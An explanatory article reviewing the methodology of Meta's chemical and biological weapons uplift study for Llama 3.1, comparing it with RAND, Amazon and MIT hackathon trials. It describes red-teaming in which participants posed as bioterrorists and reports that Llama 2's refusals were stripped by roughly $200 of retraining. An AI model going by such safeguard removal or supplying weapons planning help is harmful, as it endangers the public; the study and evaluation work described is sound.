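# Meta's chemical and biological weapons uplift study for Llama 3

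## What Meta tested and what it published

In July 2024 Meta released a family of large language models called Llama 3.1 and let anyone download them. As part of its safety testing, it had studied whether the models might help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. Experts then graded the plans. Meta reported that the teams with Llama 3 did not produce significantly better plans, and it judged the risk of releasing the models to be low.

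Researchers call the quantity that such a study measures *uplift*: how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. In Meta's study those tools were the internet. The teams with internet access only made up the *control condition*, and the teams that also had Llama 3 made up the *LLM condition* (LLM stands for large language model). Put as arithmetic:

uplift = average score in the LLM condition − average score in the control condition

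Neither average means much without the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that the plans written with Llama 3 average six points out of ten. If the internet-only plans also average six, the graders saw no benefit from the model, but if those plans average three, the model doubled the score.

### Why open weights made the question pressing

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own machines and let people use the models through a website or a paid API. Meta publishes Llama's weights, which makes Llama an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and retrain.

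*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. More people get access to the model, and they can alter it more freely and run it on their own hardware. By default, the developer can't see what they do with it. Nor can the developer recall the model: Meta could stop offering the download, but people who already had copies could keep them and pass them on. The same features bring the benefits that advocates of open release cite, such as wider research and more competition, which were why Meta wanted to publish the model.

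A company that keeps its model's weights private can add a filter or cut off a customer if it discovers a problem after release. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using it to develop illegal weapons, but Kapoor and colleagues note that such terms are generally hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, but someone who runs Llama on their own computer can leave it out. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of an international review of AI safety published in February 2026, singles out misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to do most of what it can about a dangerous capability before release, and for that it needs to measure the capability.

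The measurement needs a baseline, and there is more than one candidate. Kapoor and colleagues speak of *marginal risk*, the extent to which open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or beyond older technology such as web search. Meta compared Llama 3 with the older technology. That is probably the more demanding comparison for a developer, since a would-be attacker who already has a closed chatbot should gain less from a second one than a person who has only a search engine. (This assumes that the control teams really did work without any chatbot.)

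Comparing each new model with a baseline of people who have no AI also gives a developer a chance to notice risk that builds up gradually. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert panel's review of the evidence, warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds only a little risk over the last, but developers can eventually release something unacceptably dangerous. A developer that always compares its new model with existing AI will miss this buildup.

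### The release sequence

Meta published the models in two steps. On 18 April 2024 it released Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. A version with about 400 billion parameters was still in training. In a blog post that day, Meta (2024) wrote that it would decide "when, whether, and how to open source" this larger model after safety evaluations in the coming months.

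On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which included new versions of the 8B and 70B models and a larger model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper that Meta's Llama team published the same day, reports results only for the 3.1 models but calls them "Llama 3" for brevity, so "Llama 3" in the weapons study means Llama 3.1.

The 405B model was a large advance for open-weight models. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as it used for the largest Llama 2 model the year before. Meta found that it performed about as well as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on a variety of tasks. Reassuring results from weaker open models therefore could not settle much about the 405B model's risks.

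Because of the April promise, a bad result in the July evaluations could in principle have kept the 405B weights private. Meta did not say in either of its two blog posts what level of uplift would have stopped the release. It later included uplift studies in its Frontier AI Framework, the company's written procedure for assessing its most capable models. Under that framework, the planned kind of release (internal, limited or full) informs the testing that comes before it.

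### An earlier experiment without a control group

Researchers had already tested whether a Llama model could help with a biological attack, and their experiment shows the problem with not having an internet-only group for comparison. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants. Some knew no biology, and others were biology graduate students. For one to three hours, they played would-be bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and they were told to make their pretended intentions as obvious as possible.

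Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 side by side. One was Meta's chat model as released, which was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Outside developers had retrained the other to answer without refusing, and the research team had trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the models suggested.

The standard model almost always refused, while the retrained model nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. No participant gathered all the necessary information on the researchers' private checklist, although one came close. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of retraining the model to remove its refusals at about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million for an individual to rent the computing power to train such a model from scratch.

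The experiment is good evidence about refusals. It showed that a safeguard that worked well in the released model disappeared after a little retraining, which anyone with the weights can do.

The study is weak evidence about uplift because every participant had both a language model and the web, so no one's results could show what the web alone would have given them. This gap matters because the researchers acknowledged that online resources and scientific publications held enough information to work out several feasible routes. Where participants had missed a piece of key information, members of the team asked the retrained model for it directly and found that it could supply the answer when asked the right question. That shows what the model can produce for someone who already knows what to ask, but a novice may never think to ask it.

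Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They replied that even if the same information is available elsewhere, a model makes complicated material easier to understand and spares people the search through many pages, and that this ease affects what people attempt. This is plausible, but measuring how much the model helps requires a control group that attempts the same task without it. Gopal and colleagues also said that their worry was about more capable future models. A control group in 2023 would not have shown whether that worry was justified.

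The complaint about missing controls extended beyond this hackathon. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay on the sources behind a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models, traced most of the cited evidence on biological risk to a single experiment without a control group. According to the essay, the best remaining evidence was statements by the AI company Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded more mildly that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models across several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons. The *International AI Safety Report* says that in early studies with an internet-only group, people without AI found bioweapon-related information at similar rates to people who also had a 2023 chatbot.

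The main strength of the study's design is that Meta gave some teams only internet access, as a comparison for the teams that had the model. The hackathon had no such comparison, and it used a considerably weaker model.

### Four texts and their wording

Meta described the July study in three places. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the fullest account, in five paragraphs. Meta's blog post of the same day, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), gives a shorter one. The model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model on the download site, has a single sentence on the study; Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* is one such card. Meta had already mentioned an uplift test in April, in the model card for the first Llama 3 models. That card uses the abbreviation CBRNE, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

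| Text | Models named or covered | What Meta set out to assess | Result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 model card, April 2024 | 8B and 70B | Whether the model provides expert knowledge and lowers barriers to CBRNE misuse, compared with web search | None |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | 70B and 405B | Whether Llama 3 could meaningfully increase actors' ability to *plan* chemical or biological attacks | "no significant uplift"; "low risk" from release |
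| Meta, blog post, July 2024 | 405B | Whether the model could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to *plan or carry out* such attacks, compared with the internet | No "meaningful uplift" detected |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 model card | Llama 3.1 models | The same as in the blog post, with no baseline named | None |

The technical paper's two findings are different kinds of claim. "No significant uplift" concerns the scores. In statistics, a difference is conventionally called significant if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty when the model has no effect. Meta didn't write "statistically significant" in these paragraphs, but it attributed the finding to a "quantitative analysis" and mentioned calculating the sample size needed, so the technical sense is the natural reading. Meta reported the same result when it analyzed the 70B and 405B models separately,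 and the chemical and biological scenarios separately.

Meta judged the risk "low", meaning that publishing the models would add little to the existing danger of chemical or biological attacks. This leaves open how large that danger already was. Test scores alone cannot establish that the added risk is low. The judgement also assumes that the participants resembled the people who might attempt such attacks, that what those people lack is a better written plan, and that nobody will get much more out of the model after release than the teams did in six hours. These assumptions may be right. Meta wrote that it reached its assessment after "validating" the results with experts on these weapons, but did not describe what the validation involved or whether any of the experts disagreed.

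The blog post contains neither phrase. Meta wrote there that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". "Meaningful" refers to the size of an effect, which is different from statistical significance. A very large study can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter, and a small study can miss one that matters a great deal. Ruling out a meaningful uplift requires deciding how much uplift would be meaningful, and Meta gave no figure. However, saying that it had "not detected" a meaningful uplift is a weaker claim than saying there was none.

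The likeliest explanation is that somebody put a statistical result into plain language. Meta's work on cyberattacks, which it published at the same time, supports this reading. It ran an uplift study there too, in which 62 volunteers attempted hacking exercises first with the internet alone and then with Llama 3 405B added. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), the separate paper that Meta devoted to its cyber tests, puts the outcome explicitly: no "statistically significant uplift" in completion rates over people who had search engines. In the blog post this became, together with the results of several other cyber tests, the statement that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift". If the same thing happened to the weapons result, the blog's wording carries no information beyond the paper's, and a reader should not take "meaningful" as a second finding. (The weapons study has no paper of its own,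 and Meta did not publish its number of participants.)

The technical paper describes the aim as testing whether Llama 3 helps people *plan* an attack, which matches the study, in which teams wrote plans. The blog post and the model card widen the aim to "plan or carry out", although nobody in the study carried out an attack and the blog post itself describes only expert review of attack plans. The blog post's "malicious actors" were recruited participants working on a fictitious task. These differences may not be deliberate, but someone who read only the blog post would think the study gives broader assurance than it can.

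Someone who downloaded the model and read its card would learn that Meta had performed uplift testing but not what the results were. The study is also easy to overlook. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by Meta. Anthropic's trial had the same basic design as Meta's, comparing a group that had only the internet with a group that also had the model. The institute may have counted only trials of more recent models.

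The April test is harder to assess because Meta described it in one sentence. Outside CBRNE experts conducted it. As in July, the comparison was with web search, but this time the test assessed the model's ability to provide expert knowledge accurately and to reduce barriers to misuse. The model card does not mention teams, written plans or a control group. The test could have been a controlled trial, or a few specialists could have questioned the model and compared its answers with search engine results. Meta presumably found nothing it considered alarming, since it released the 8B and 70B models, but it did not publish the findings.

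The April test was broader in one respect, because it covered all five kinds of weapon. The July model card keeps the CBRNE heading, but the test it describes there covers only chemical and biological weapons. The April test is the only uplift test for radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that Meta mentions in these four texts, and Meta ran it on smaller models than the 405B.

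## Setting up the exercise: people, scenarios, time and tools

Meta recruited people with experience in relevant scientific or operational fields and gave each pair either a chemical or a biological scenario. It called their attack plans *operational plans*. Specialists in CBRNE weapons helped design the exercise, and Meta ran a preliminary study to check the design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers the whole set-up in three short paragraphs.

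Researchers have since written a good deal about how such exercises go wrong. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which RAND first issued as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI changes human performance. An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, is an experiment in which chance decides who gets the thing being tested. Meta's choices can be compared with the difficulties the paper lists and with the set-ups of later trials.

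### Who took part

Meta grouped participants into low-skill and moderate-skill teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. These definitions are loose, because somebody with relevant experience but no formal training might be a keen amateur scientist or might have organised complicated logistics, and those two people would write quite different plans.

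Amazon's 2026 study specified participants' expertise more precisely than Meta's did. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) set a maximum level of expertise for each type of weapon and a minimum for every type except nuclear. For the biological scenarios, participants needed to have completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a life sciences degree. Another team could use that description to recruit similar people, but Meta's description is not specific enough for this.

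Including both classes was sensible, because a model could help them in different ways. The low-skill teams directly test the common fear that chatbots will let untrained people do what used to take training. But novices have trouble noticing wrong answers and knowing what to ask next. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, offered this as one explanation of why novices in their laboratory trial got less out of the models than the models' test scores had suggested. People with some training can check what the model tells them, and they probably start closer to a workable plan. If Llama 3 helped only one class, averaging over both would make the effect look smaller. Separate results for each class would show the difference, but Meta mentions breakdowns only by model and by type of weapon.

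An uplift study cannot recruit real attackers, so other people have to stand in for them. Paskov and colleagues point out that the students and professionals who do this differ from attackers in motives and constraints. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI company's own employees may be more technically sophisticated than most attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject. Meta used internal volunteers for its cyberattack study but does not say where it found the participants for the weapons study.

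### Pairs or individuals

Two people can divide the research and catch each other's mistakes, as real conspirators might. RAND's earlier attack-planning exercise also used groups. But each pair writes only one plan, so sixty participants produce thirty plans to compare instead of sixty, and chance has more influence on the averages.

A partner can also do some of what a model does, such as suggesting an approach or spotting a gap. If so, the control teams already had part of the benefit, and the study would understate how much Llama 3 helps someone working alone. Amazon's participants each wrote their own plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial in which the researchers wanted to isolate participants as far as possible so that they could not copy one another. They accepted that AI use in groups also matters if groups are the threat.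 Meta reports only on pairs, but it could have found out how much the partner mattered by having some people in each condition work alone.

### The scenario and the clock

The scenarios covered four stages of an attack: acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon, and delivering it. Meta designed them to draw out detailed plans that dealt with restricted materials, real laboratory protocols and the risk of discovery. A plan can fail at any stage, so a test of only one would miss help with the others. But covering all four left less time for detail on each. If participants divided their six hours evenly, they had ninety minutes per stage, including the writing.

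It is unclear how much Meta's scenarios fixed in advance. Amazon gave each participant an agent, a target and a persona with a life history and a path to radicalisation. Fixing these details makes the plans easier to compare, since everyone is solving the same problem. But it also means participants don't choose between options, a part of planning where a model might help a great deal or steer people badly. Either way, Meta's scenarios could cover only some of the ways to carry out an attack. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

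A six-hour session is short enough for organisers to watch in full, and participants can't consult a chatbot or swap notes overnight. The model also stays the same throughout, whereas one of the interviewed experts described a commercial model that began refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment.

Short sessions also protect against dropout. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Dropout distorts a comparison when it differs between the conditions. If the weakest control teams give up in frustration, the remaining plans overstate how well the control group did, and the measured uplift shrinks. Meta gives no figure for dropout, but it seems unlikely to have mattered much over six hours.

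A short session is unrealistic because attackers can take weeks or months, but it is hard to say which way this biases the result. It could exaggerate the model's benefit, since a model saves time on searching and that matters most when time is limited. It could also understate the benefit, because people need time to learn how to question a model and to review its answers.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks and collected their best answers at regular intervals. The scores of participants with AI models rose over time on most of the tests, while the scores of those with only the internet barely changed. If Meta's teams followed the same pattern, the comparison may have ended at six hours while the gap was still widening. The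 novices, though, were solving set biology problems, which is a different kind of work from planning an attack.

Drafts saved each hour would show whether Meta's teams were still improving when they stopped. Thin or unfinished final stages would also suggest that time was too short. Meta's graders scored the stages separately, but the company published none of the scores.

### Who got the model

Meta writes that each team "is assigned" to the control condition or the LLM condition, but does not say how. A fair comparison needs the two sets of teams to be alike in everything except what the study gives them, and random assignment is the standard way to achieve this.

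A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that each condition has eight teams. Without the model, moderate-skill teams average six points out of ten and low-skill teams four, and Llama 3 adds one point to any team's score. Now suppose that six of the eight control teams are moderate-skill, but only two of the eight LLM teams are:

control average = (6 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 8 = 5.5

LLM average = (2 × 7 + 6 × 5) / 8 = 5.5

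The model helped every team that had it, with a true uplift of one point, but the study shows no uplift. If the skill classes were reversed, the study would show an uplift of two points.

Chance alone can produce an imbalance like this when there are few teams. The usual remedy is to randomise separately within each skill class, so that each class splits evenly between the conditions. Meta had already sorted its participants by skill, so this would have been easy.

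The trial by Hong and colleagues is an example of full documentation. An independent statistician registered in advance when random numbers would be drawn from a public source, then used them to make the allocation. The researchers published the characteristics of both groups so that readers could check that the groups matched. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that randomisation supports a causal claim only if researchers carry it out properly. Meta may well have assigned its teams at random, since a company that took the trouble to run a preliminary study probably would have. But readers have to take this on trust, and the paper doesn't compare the teams in the two conditions.

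Another way to deal with unequal skill is to test the same people twice. Meta did this in its cyberattack study, giving each volunteer a different challenge the second time. This compares each person's results with their own, but practice on the first challenge may improve their result on the second.

Amazon combined the approaches. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. A control group planned once without the model, and a third group planned once with it. This design lets Amazon estimate separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. But no group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra day of work.

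### What the LLM teams had

Some of the LLM teams used the 70B model and others the 405B. Meta connected the models to several tools:

- web search, including the ability to read PDF files
- retrieval from a collection of hundreds of scientific papers
- code execution, with the programming language Python and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha

A language model answers mainly from what it learned in training, and it may recall a specialised paper poorly or not at all. With *retrieval*, software searches a separate collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can base its answer on text it never memorised. Meta used a keyword search to find relevant papers for its collection and loaded them into the system before the exercise.

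Such tools belong in the test because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers. Testing the model alone could therefore understate what people will do with it. A decision about release should depend on how much the model and its tools help together.

The drawback is that the two conditions differ in more than access to the model. Meta had already done part of the LLM teams' research by assembling hundreds of papers on the subject. The control teams had to find their own, and Meta does not say whether they could access the same papers, some of which may have been behind paywalls. If the LLM teams had written better plans, it would have been impossible to tell whether Llama 3 or the supplied papers made the difference.

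Zhang and colleagues found that participants with AI models did better on seven of their eight tests. The exception was a virology task for which the researchers had given participants the key published paper. Average scores on that task were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. The researchers suspect that the models had less to add because participants no longer had to search for the paper, but they had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. If finding the right literature is much of the difficulty, Meta gave one group a considerable advantage by providing a ready-made collection only to them.

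This flaw should have pushed Meta's result towards finding an uplift. Since Meta found no significant uplift, the extra papers probably do not explain the result, unless retrieval made the answers worse. A keyword search can return papers that share vocabulary with a question but do not help to answer it, and irrelevant passages can make a model's answers less accurate. Meta could have separated these effects by adding a group of teams that had the internet and the same papers in an ordinary searchable folder, but no model.

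### What the control teams had

Control teams could use "internet-based resources only", which taken literally would include ChatGPT. Meta presumably told these teams not to use chatbots, since it calls theirs the "web-only" condition, but it does not mention blocking chatbots. It also does not mention the AI-written summaries that search engines have begun to place above their results.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can affect a control group. *Contamination* occurs when control participants use an AI tool themselves. *Spillover* occurs when they benefit from one indirectly, for example by talking to someone who has it. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who are not given the drug probably cannot obtain it.

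Either problem raises the control scores and so makes the uplift look smaller. If a quarter of the control teams secretly used a chatbot that helped them as much as Llama 3 helped the LLM teams, the measured uplift would be three quarters of the true uplift. A large benefit would disappear from the results only if nearly all the control teams cheated.

Later trials described their precautions against AI use in the control group. Hong and colleagues issued laptops and phones with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Afterwards, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested letting participants confess without penalty after the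 study, so that researchers can exclude their data. Browser logs from Meta's six-hour sessions would probably show whether its control participants used AI, if Meta kept any.

A control group should not necessarily be entirely free of AI. If search engines now include AI summaries, an attacker without Llama has those summaries too. A study of what Llama adds to today's internet should arguably leave them switched on, while a study of what AI adds in total should switch them off. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one was used.

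### Practice and effort

People vary widely in how much they benefit from using a chatbot. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used one would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about the technology. Meta does not say whether its participants had used language models before or whether it trained them on Llama 3.

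Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought that participants should have training or prior experience in studies that aim to measure the most a model can do. They also saw a risk in training only the group that gets the model, because the training might also teach the subject itself. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone four hours of general training before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although pictures of an experiment can help a model diagnose a problem.

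One way to detect underuse is to have the model attempt the task alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If the model alone outperforms people using it, they are not using its full ability. Zhang and colleagues found this on many of their tests. Meta reports no plans written by Llama 3 alone, so readers cannot tell whether the LLM teams gained little because the model could not help much or because they did not know how to use it well.

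Untrained users may have represented the public fairly in 2024, but a downloaded model remains available for years while the people using it become more skilled. Another expert in the RAND interviews complained that studies often fail to distinguish how well people can use AI now from how well they could use a released model a few years later. For open weights, that later ability matters more, and a six-hour session with inexperienced users would provide little evidence about it.

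Motivation is harder to imitate. Real attackers may be persistent and deeply committed, whereas Meta's participants were spending six hours on a fictitious task. McCaslin and colleagues suggest combining an hourly wage with bonuses for reaching milestones. However, bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants on their written tasks an hourly wage with no reward for performance, so those participants had little to gain from breaking the rules. Meta says nothing about pay. If its participants made only a modest effort, both groups would probably have written short, generic plans, leaving little room for a difference between the groups.

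Participants also knew whether they had the model, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot as there is for a pill. Teams with Llama 3 may have worked harder because they expected to do well, or they may have relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. Control teams may have felt unlucky to be without it. Paskov and colleagues treat such expectations as a problem in a study meant to isolate what the model can do, but note that expectations are also part of how people use AI in real life.

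Meta also does not report how often Llama 3 refused to answer. A team that spent much of its six hours trying to get past the refusals of a model trained to decline such requests would have had little help from it, so the result depends heavily on which version of Llama 3 the teams were given.

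## How experts scored the plans

After the six hours, experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded each plan separately on the four stages of an attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. The qualities they rated at each stage included scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection, and the probability of success in both the scientific and the operational work, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta then used a Delphi process, in which experts reconsider their ratings after learning what their colleagues think, and combined the stage scores into one "comprehensive score" per plan. It used these final scores to compare the two conditions.

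Nobody could test the plans by carrying them out, so every score was an opinion. A mixed panel makes sense because a plan with sound biology can still fail if the people behind it are arrested when they first try to buy supplies. But experts from different fields can judge the same plan very differently. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues asked both technical and operational experts how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties. For the biological plans that participants wrote or revised with the model, the technical experts' estimates averaged 2.6% and the operational experts' averaged 19.6%.

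Gupta and colleagues consulted a database of past incidents that provides a rough check on those numbers. None of 89 biological plots in it caused 100 or more casualties, the goal in their scenario. The operational experts' figure looks much too high by comparison, perhaps because they took the biology for granted.

### How a Delphi process works

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, describes the usual procedure. Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers without names, which prevents a dominant member from swaying the rest. The experts rate everything again, and the organisers choose how many rounds to run.

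In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey, who helped invent the Delphi method, reported that ratings usually converge, mostly between the first and second rounds. He also reported that accuracy rose from round to round where researchers could check the answers. An expert who has overlooked a missing step in an attack plan may notice it after seeing that a colleague gave the plan a much lower score.

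People also change their ratings because they don't want to be the odd one out. *Identification of Response Options to Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining*, a Delphi study about Ghana, cites earlier research which found that social and psychological pressure strongly influences changes of opinion. Suppose three experts give a plan 3, 4 and 8, and only the third has understood an unusual but workable idea in it. After seeing each other's ratings, they settle on 4, 4 and 5. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from five points to one, but the average has fallen from 5.0 to 4.3, further from the score the plan deserved.

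Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but how strong depends on the kind of question. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the spread of answers tracked accuracy more closely for short-range predictions than for facts that people could look up. Researchers can eventually check the answers to both kinds of question, but they have no such answer for a fictitious attack plan, so they can't tell how reassuring a panel's agreement on one should be. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and urged people not to use it until experiments had established its principles, but researchers continued to use it widely.

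Uplift is the difference between two average scores, so if a panel marked every plan two points too low, the result would not change. Reducing random disagreement between graders makes a real difference between the conditions easier to detect, which is a good reason to use a Delphi process. Meta wrote that the process would "mitigate bias and variability". It probably did reduce variability, but it could not remove a bias that most of the panel shared. If that bias favoured one condition, it would distort the measured uplift.

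### What Meta left out about the grading

Meta does not say whether the graders knew which teams had used Llama 3. This matters because a grader who expects the model to help may read those teams' plans generously, while one who distrusts chatbots may look harder for mistakes. In a Delphi process, either bias can spread to the rest of the panel.

Hiding which plans were written with a language model may not be enough to blind the graders, since they can still recognise one from its text. Amazon concealed the condition from its graders, and staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before grading. Style is harder to remove, and the fluent, lengthy text that language models produce could earn marks for detail without making an attack more likely to succeed. Gupta and colleagues told graders not to mark down bare bullet points if the writer had covered the necessary steps and had probably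 only run out of time.

Meta also does not report how many experts graded each plan. Amazon used two technical and two operational experts, and added another when two scores differed by at least three points on an eleven-point scale or thirty percentage points on a probability estimate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial for an AI model called Beam in which one expert applied an outside firm's rubric to every participant's final protocol. Using a single grader hides any disagreement between experts, so the scores look more consistent than they are. Meta must have used at least two experts, because it reconciled their opinions, but the panel could have been very small.

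The most useful missing figure is how closely the graders agreed before they saw each other's ratings, because the process itself produces some of the agreement afterwards. If the first ratings were far apart, the final scores depended heavily on who was on the panel and how the discussion went.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of graders, whether the grading was blind, how graders resolved disagreements, and a statistic for their agreement. They wrote these rules a year after Meta's study, for tests that put questions directly to a model, so it would be unfair to say Meta broke them. But the reasons for the rules apply equally to grading attack plans, and publishing these four details would not have helped an attacker.

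### Pooling the stages into one score

Meta does not give the formula or the weights it used to combine the scores, but it presumably took some kind of average. The table shows why the choice of formula matters, using two invented plans, A and B, with a score out of ten for each of the four stages. The last column is the product of the four scores, with each score treated as a chance of success (7 becomes 0.7) and the stages assumed to be independent.

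| Invented plan | Scores for the four stages | Mean | Chance that all four stages succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.5 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.034 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.063 |
| A with its weakest stage improved | 7, 7, 7, 3 | 6.0 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.103 |
| A with a strong stage improved | 9, 7, 7, 1 | 6.0 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.044 |

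Plan A has the higher mean, but plan B is almost twice as likely to succeed, because an attack has to get through every stage and plan A nearly always fails at the last one.

The lower two rows show how this could affect a measurement of uplift. If a model adds two points to any one stage of plan A, the mean rises by half a point. The chance of success triples if that stage is the weakest, but rises by less than a third if it is a strong one. A study that compares means would treat the two kinds of help as equal, and with few teams it could easily miss both. If a model improves the science in a plan but leads its users into careless purchases, the gain and loss may cancel out and leave the mean unchanged.

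There are still good reasons to average the stage scores instead of multiplying them. Expert scores are not really probabilities, and a 1 for delivery may mean only that the team ran out of time. Real attackers might fix a weak stage by recruiting somebody or working on it for another month, in which case one low score should not rule out the whole plan. Multiplication also magnifies small grading errors. If an expert gives plan A's last stage a 2 instead of a 1, the calculated chance of success doubles, while the mean rises by only a quarter of a point.

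Averaging scores across the stages is a defensible way to measure the overall quality of the planning, particularly if the model helps a little at every stage. But it is a poor way to measure whether an attack would work, because a strong stage can make up for a hopeless one. If Meta did average the stages, that was an odd choice, since "probability of success" was one of its own metrics.

Other studies handled the problem differently. Amazon's graders rated each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, then judged the whole plan separately. A weak stage therefore counted in the overall judgment without lowering the scores for other stages. In OpenAI's study, published in early 2024, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for any later step, even a correct one, as Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A participant who made one early error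 could therefore score about the same as one who had found nothing.

### RAND's red-team study

The closest published comparison to Meta's study is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which RAND released six months earlier, in January 2024. It describes a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an adversary. RAND published every plan's score, so readers can see how expert grading works in practice.

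The main comparison involved twelve teams, or "cells", of three researchers each. They worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. RAND assigned the cells at random and did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person, far longer than Meta's teams had.

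Eight experts graded the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They scored plans from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Scores of 1 to 3 counted as "untenable", 4 to 6 as "problematic" and 7 to 9 as "satisfactory".

RAND then combined the two feasibility scores into a *viability* score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. It chose this formula because both halves of a plan must work for an attack to succeed. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3.

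| Cells | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability | Difference in viability from internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4) | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | – |
| LLM A (4) | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 (p = 0.87) |
| LLM B (4) | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |
| Both models together (8) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, and none of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Chat logs and interviews also suggested that the models made little difference. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and some thought it slowed them down.

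None of the plans reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack, but stressed that their results could not rule out a risk.

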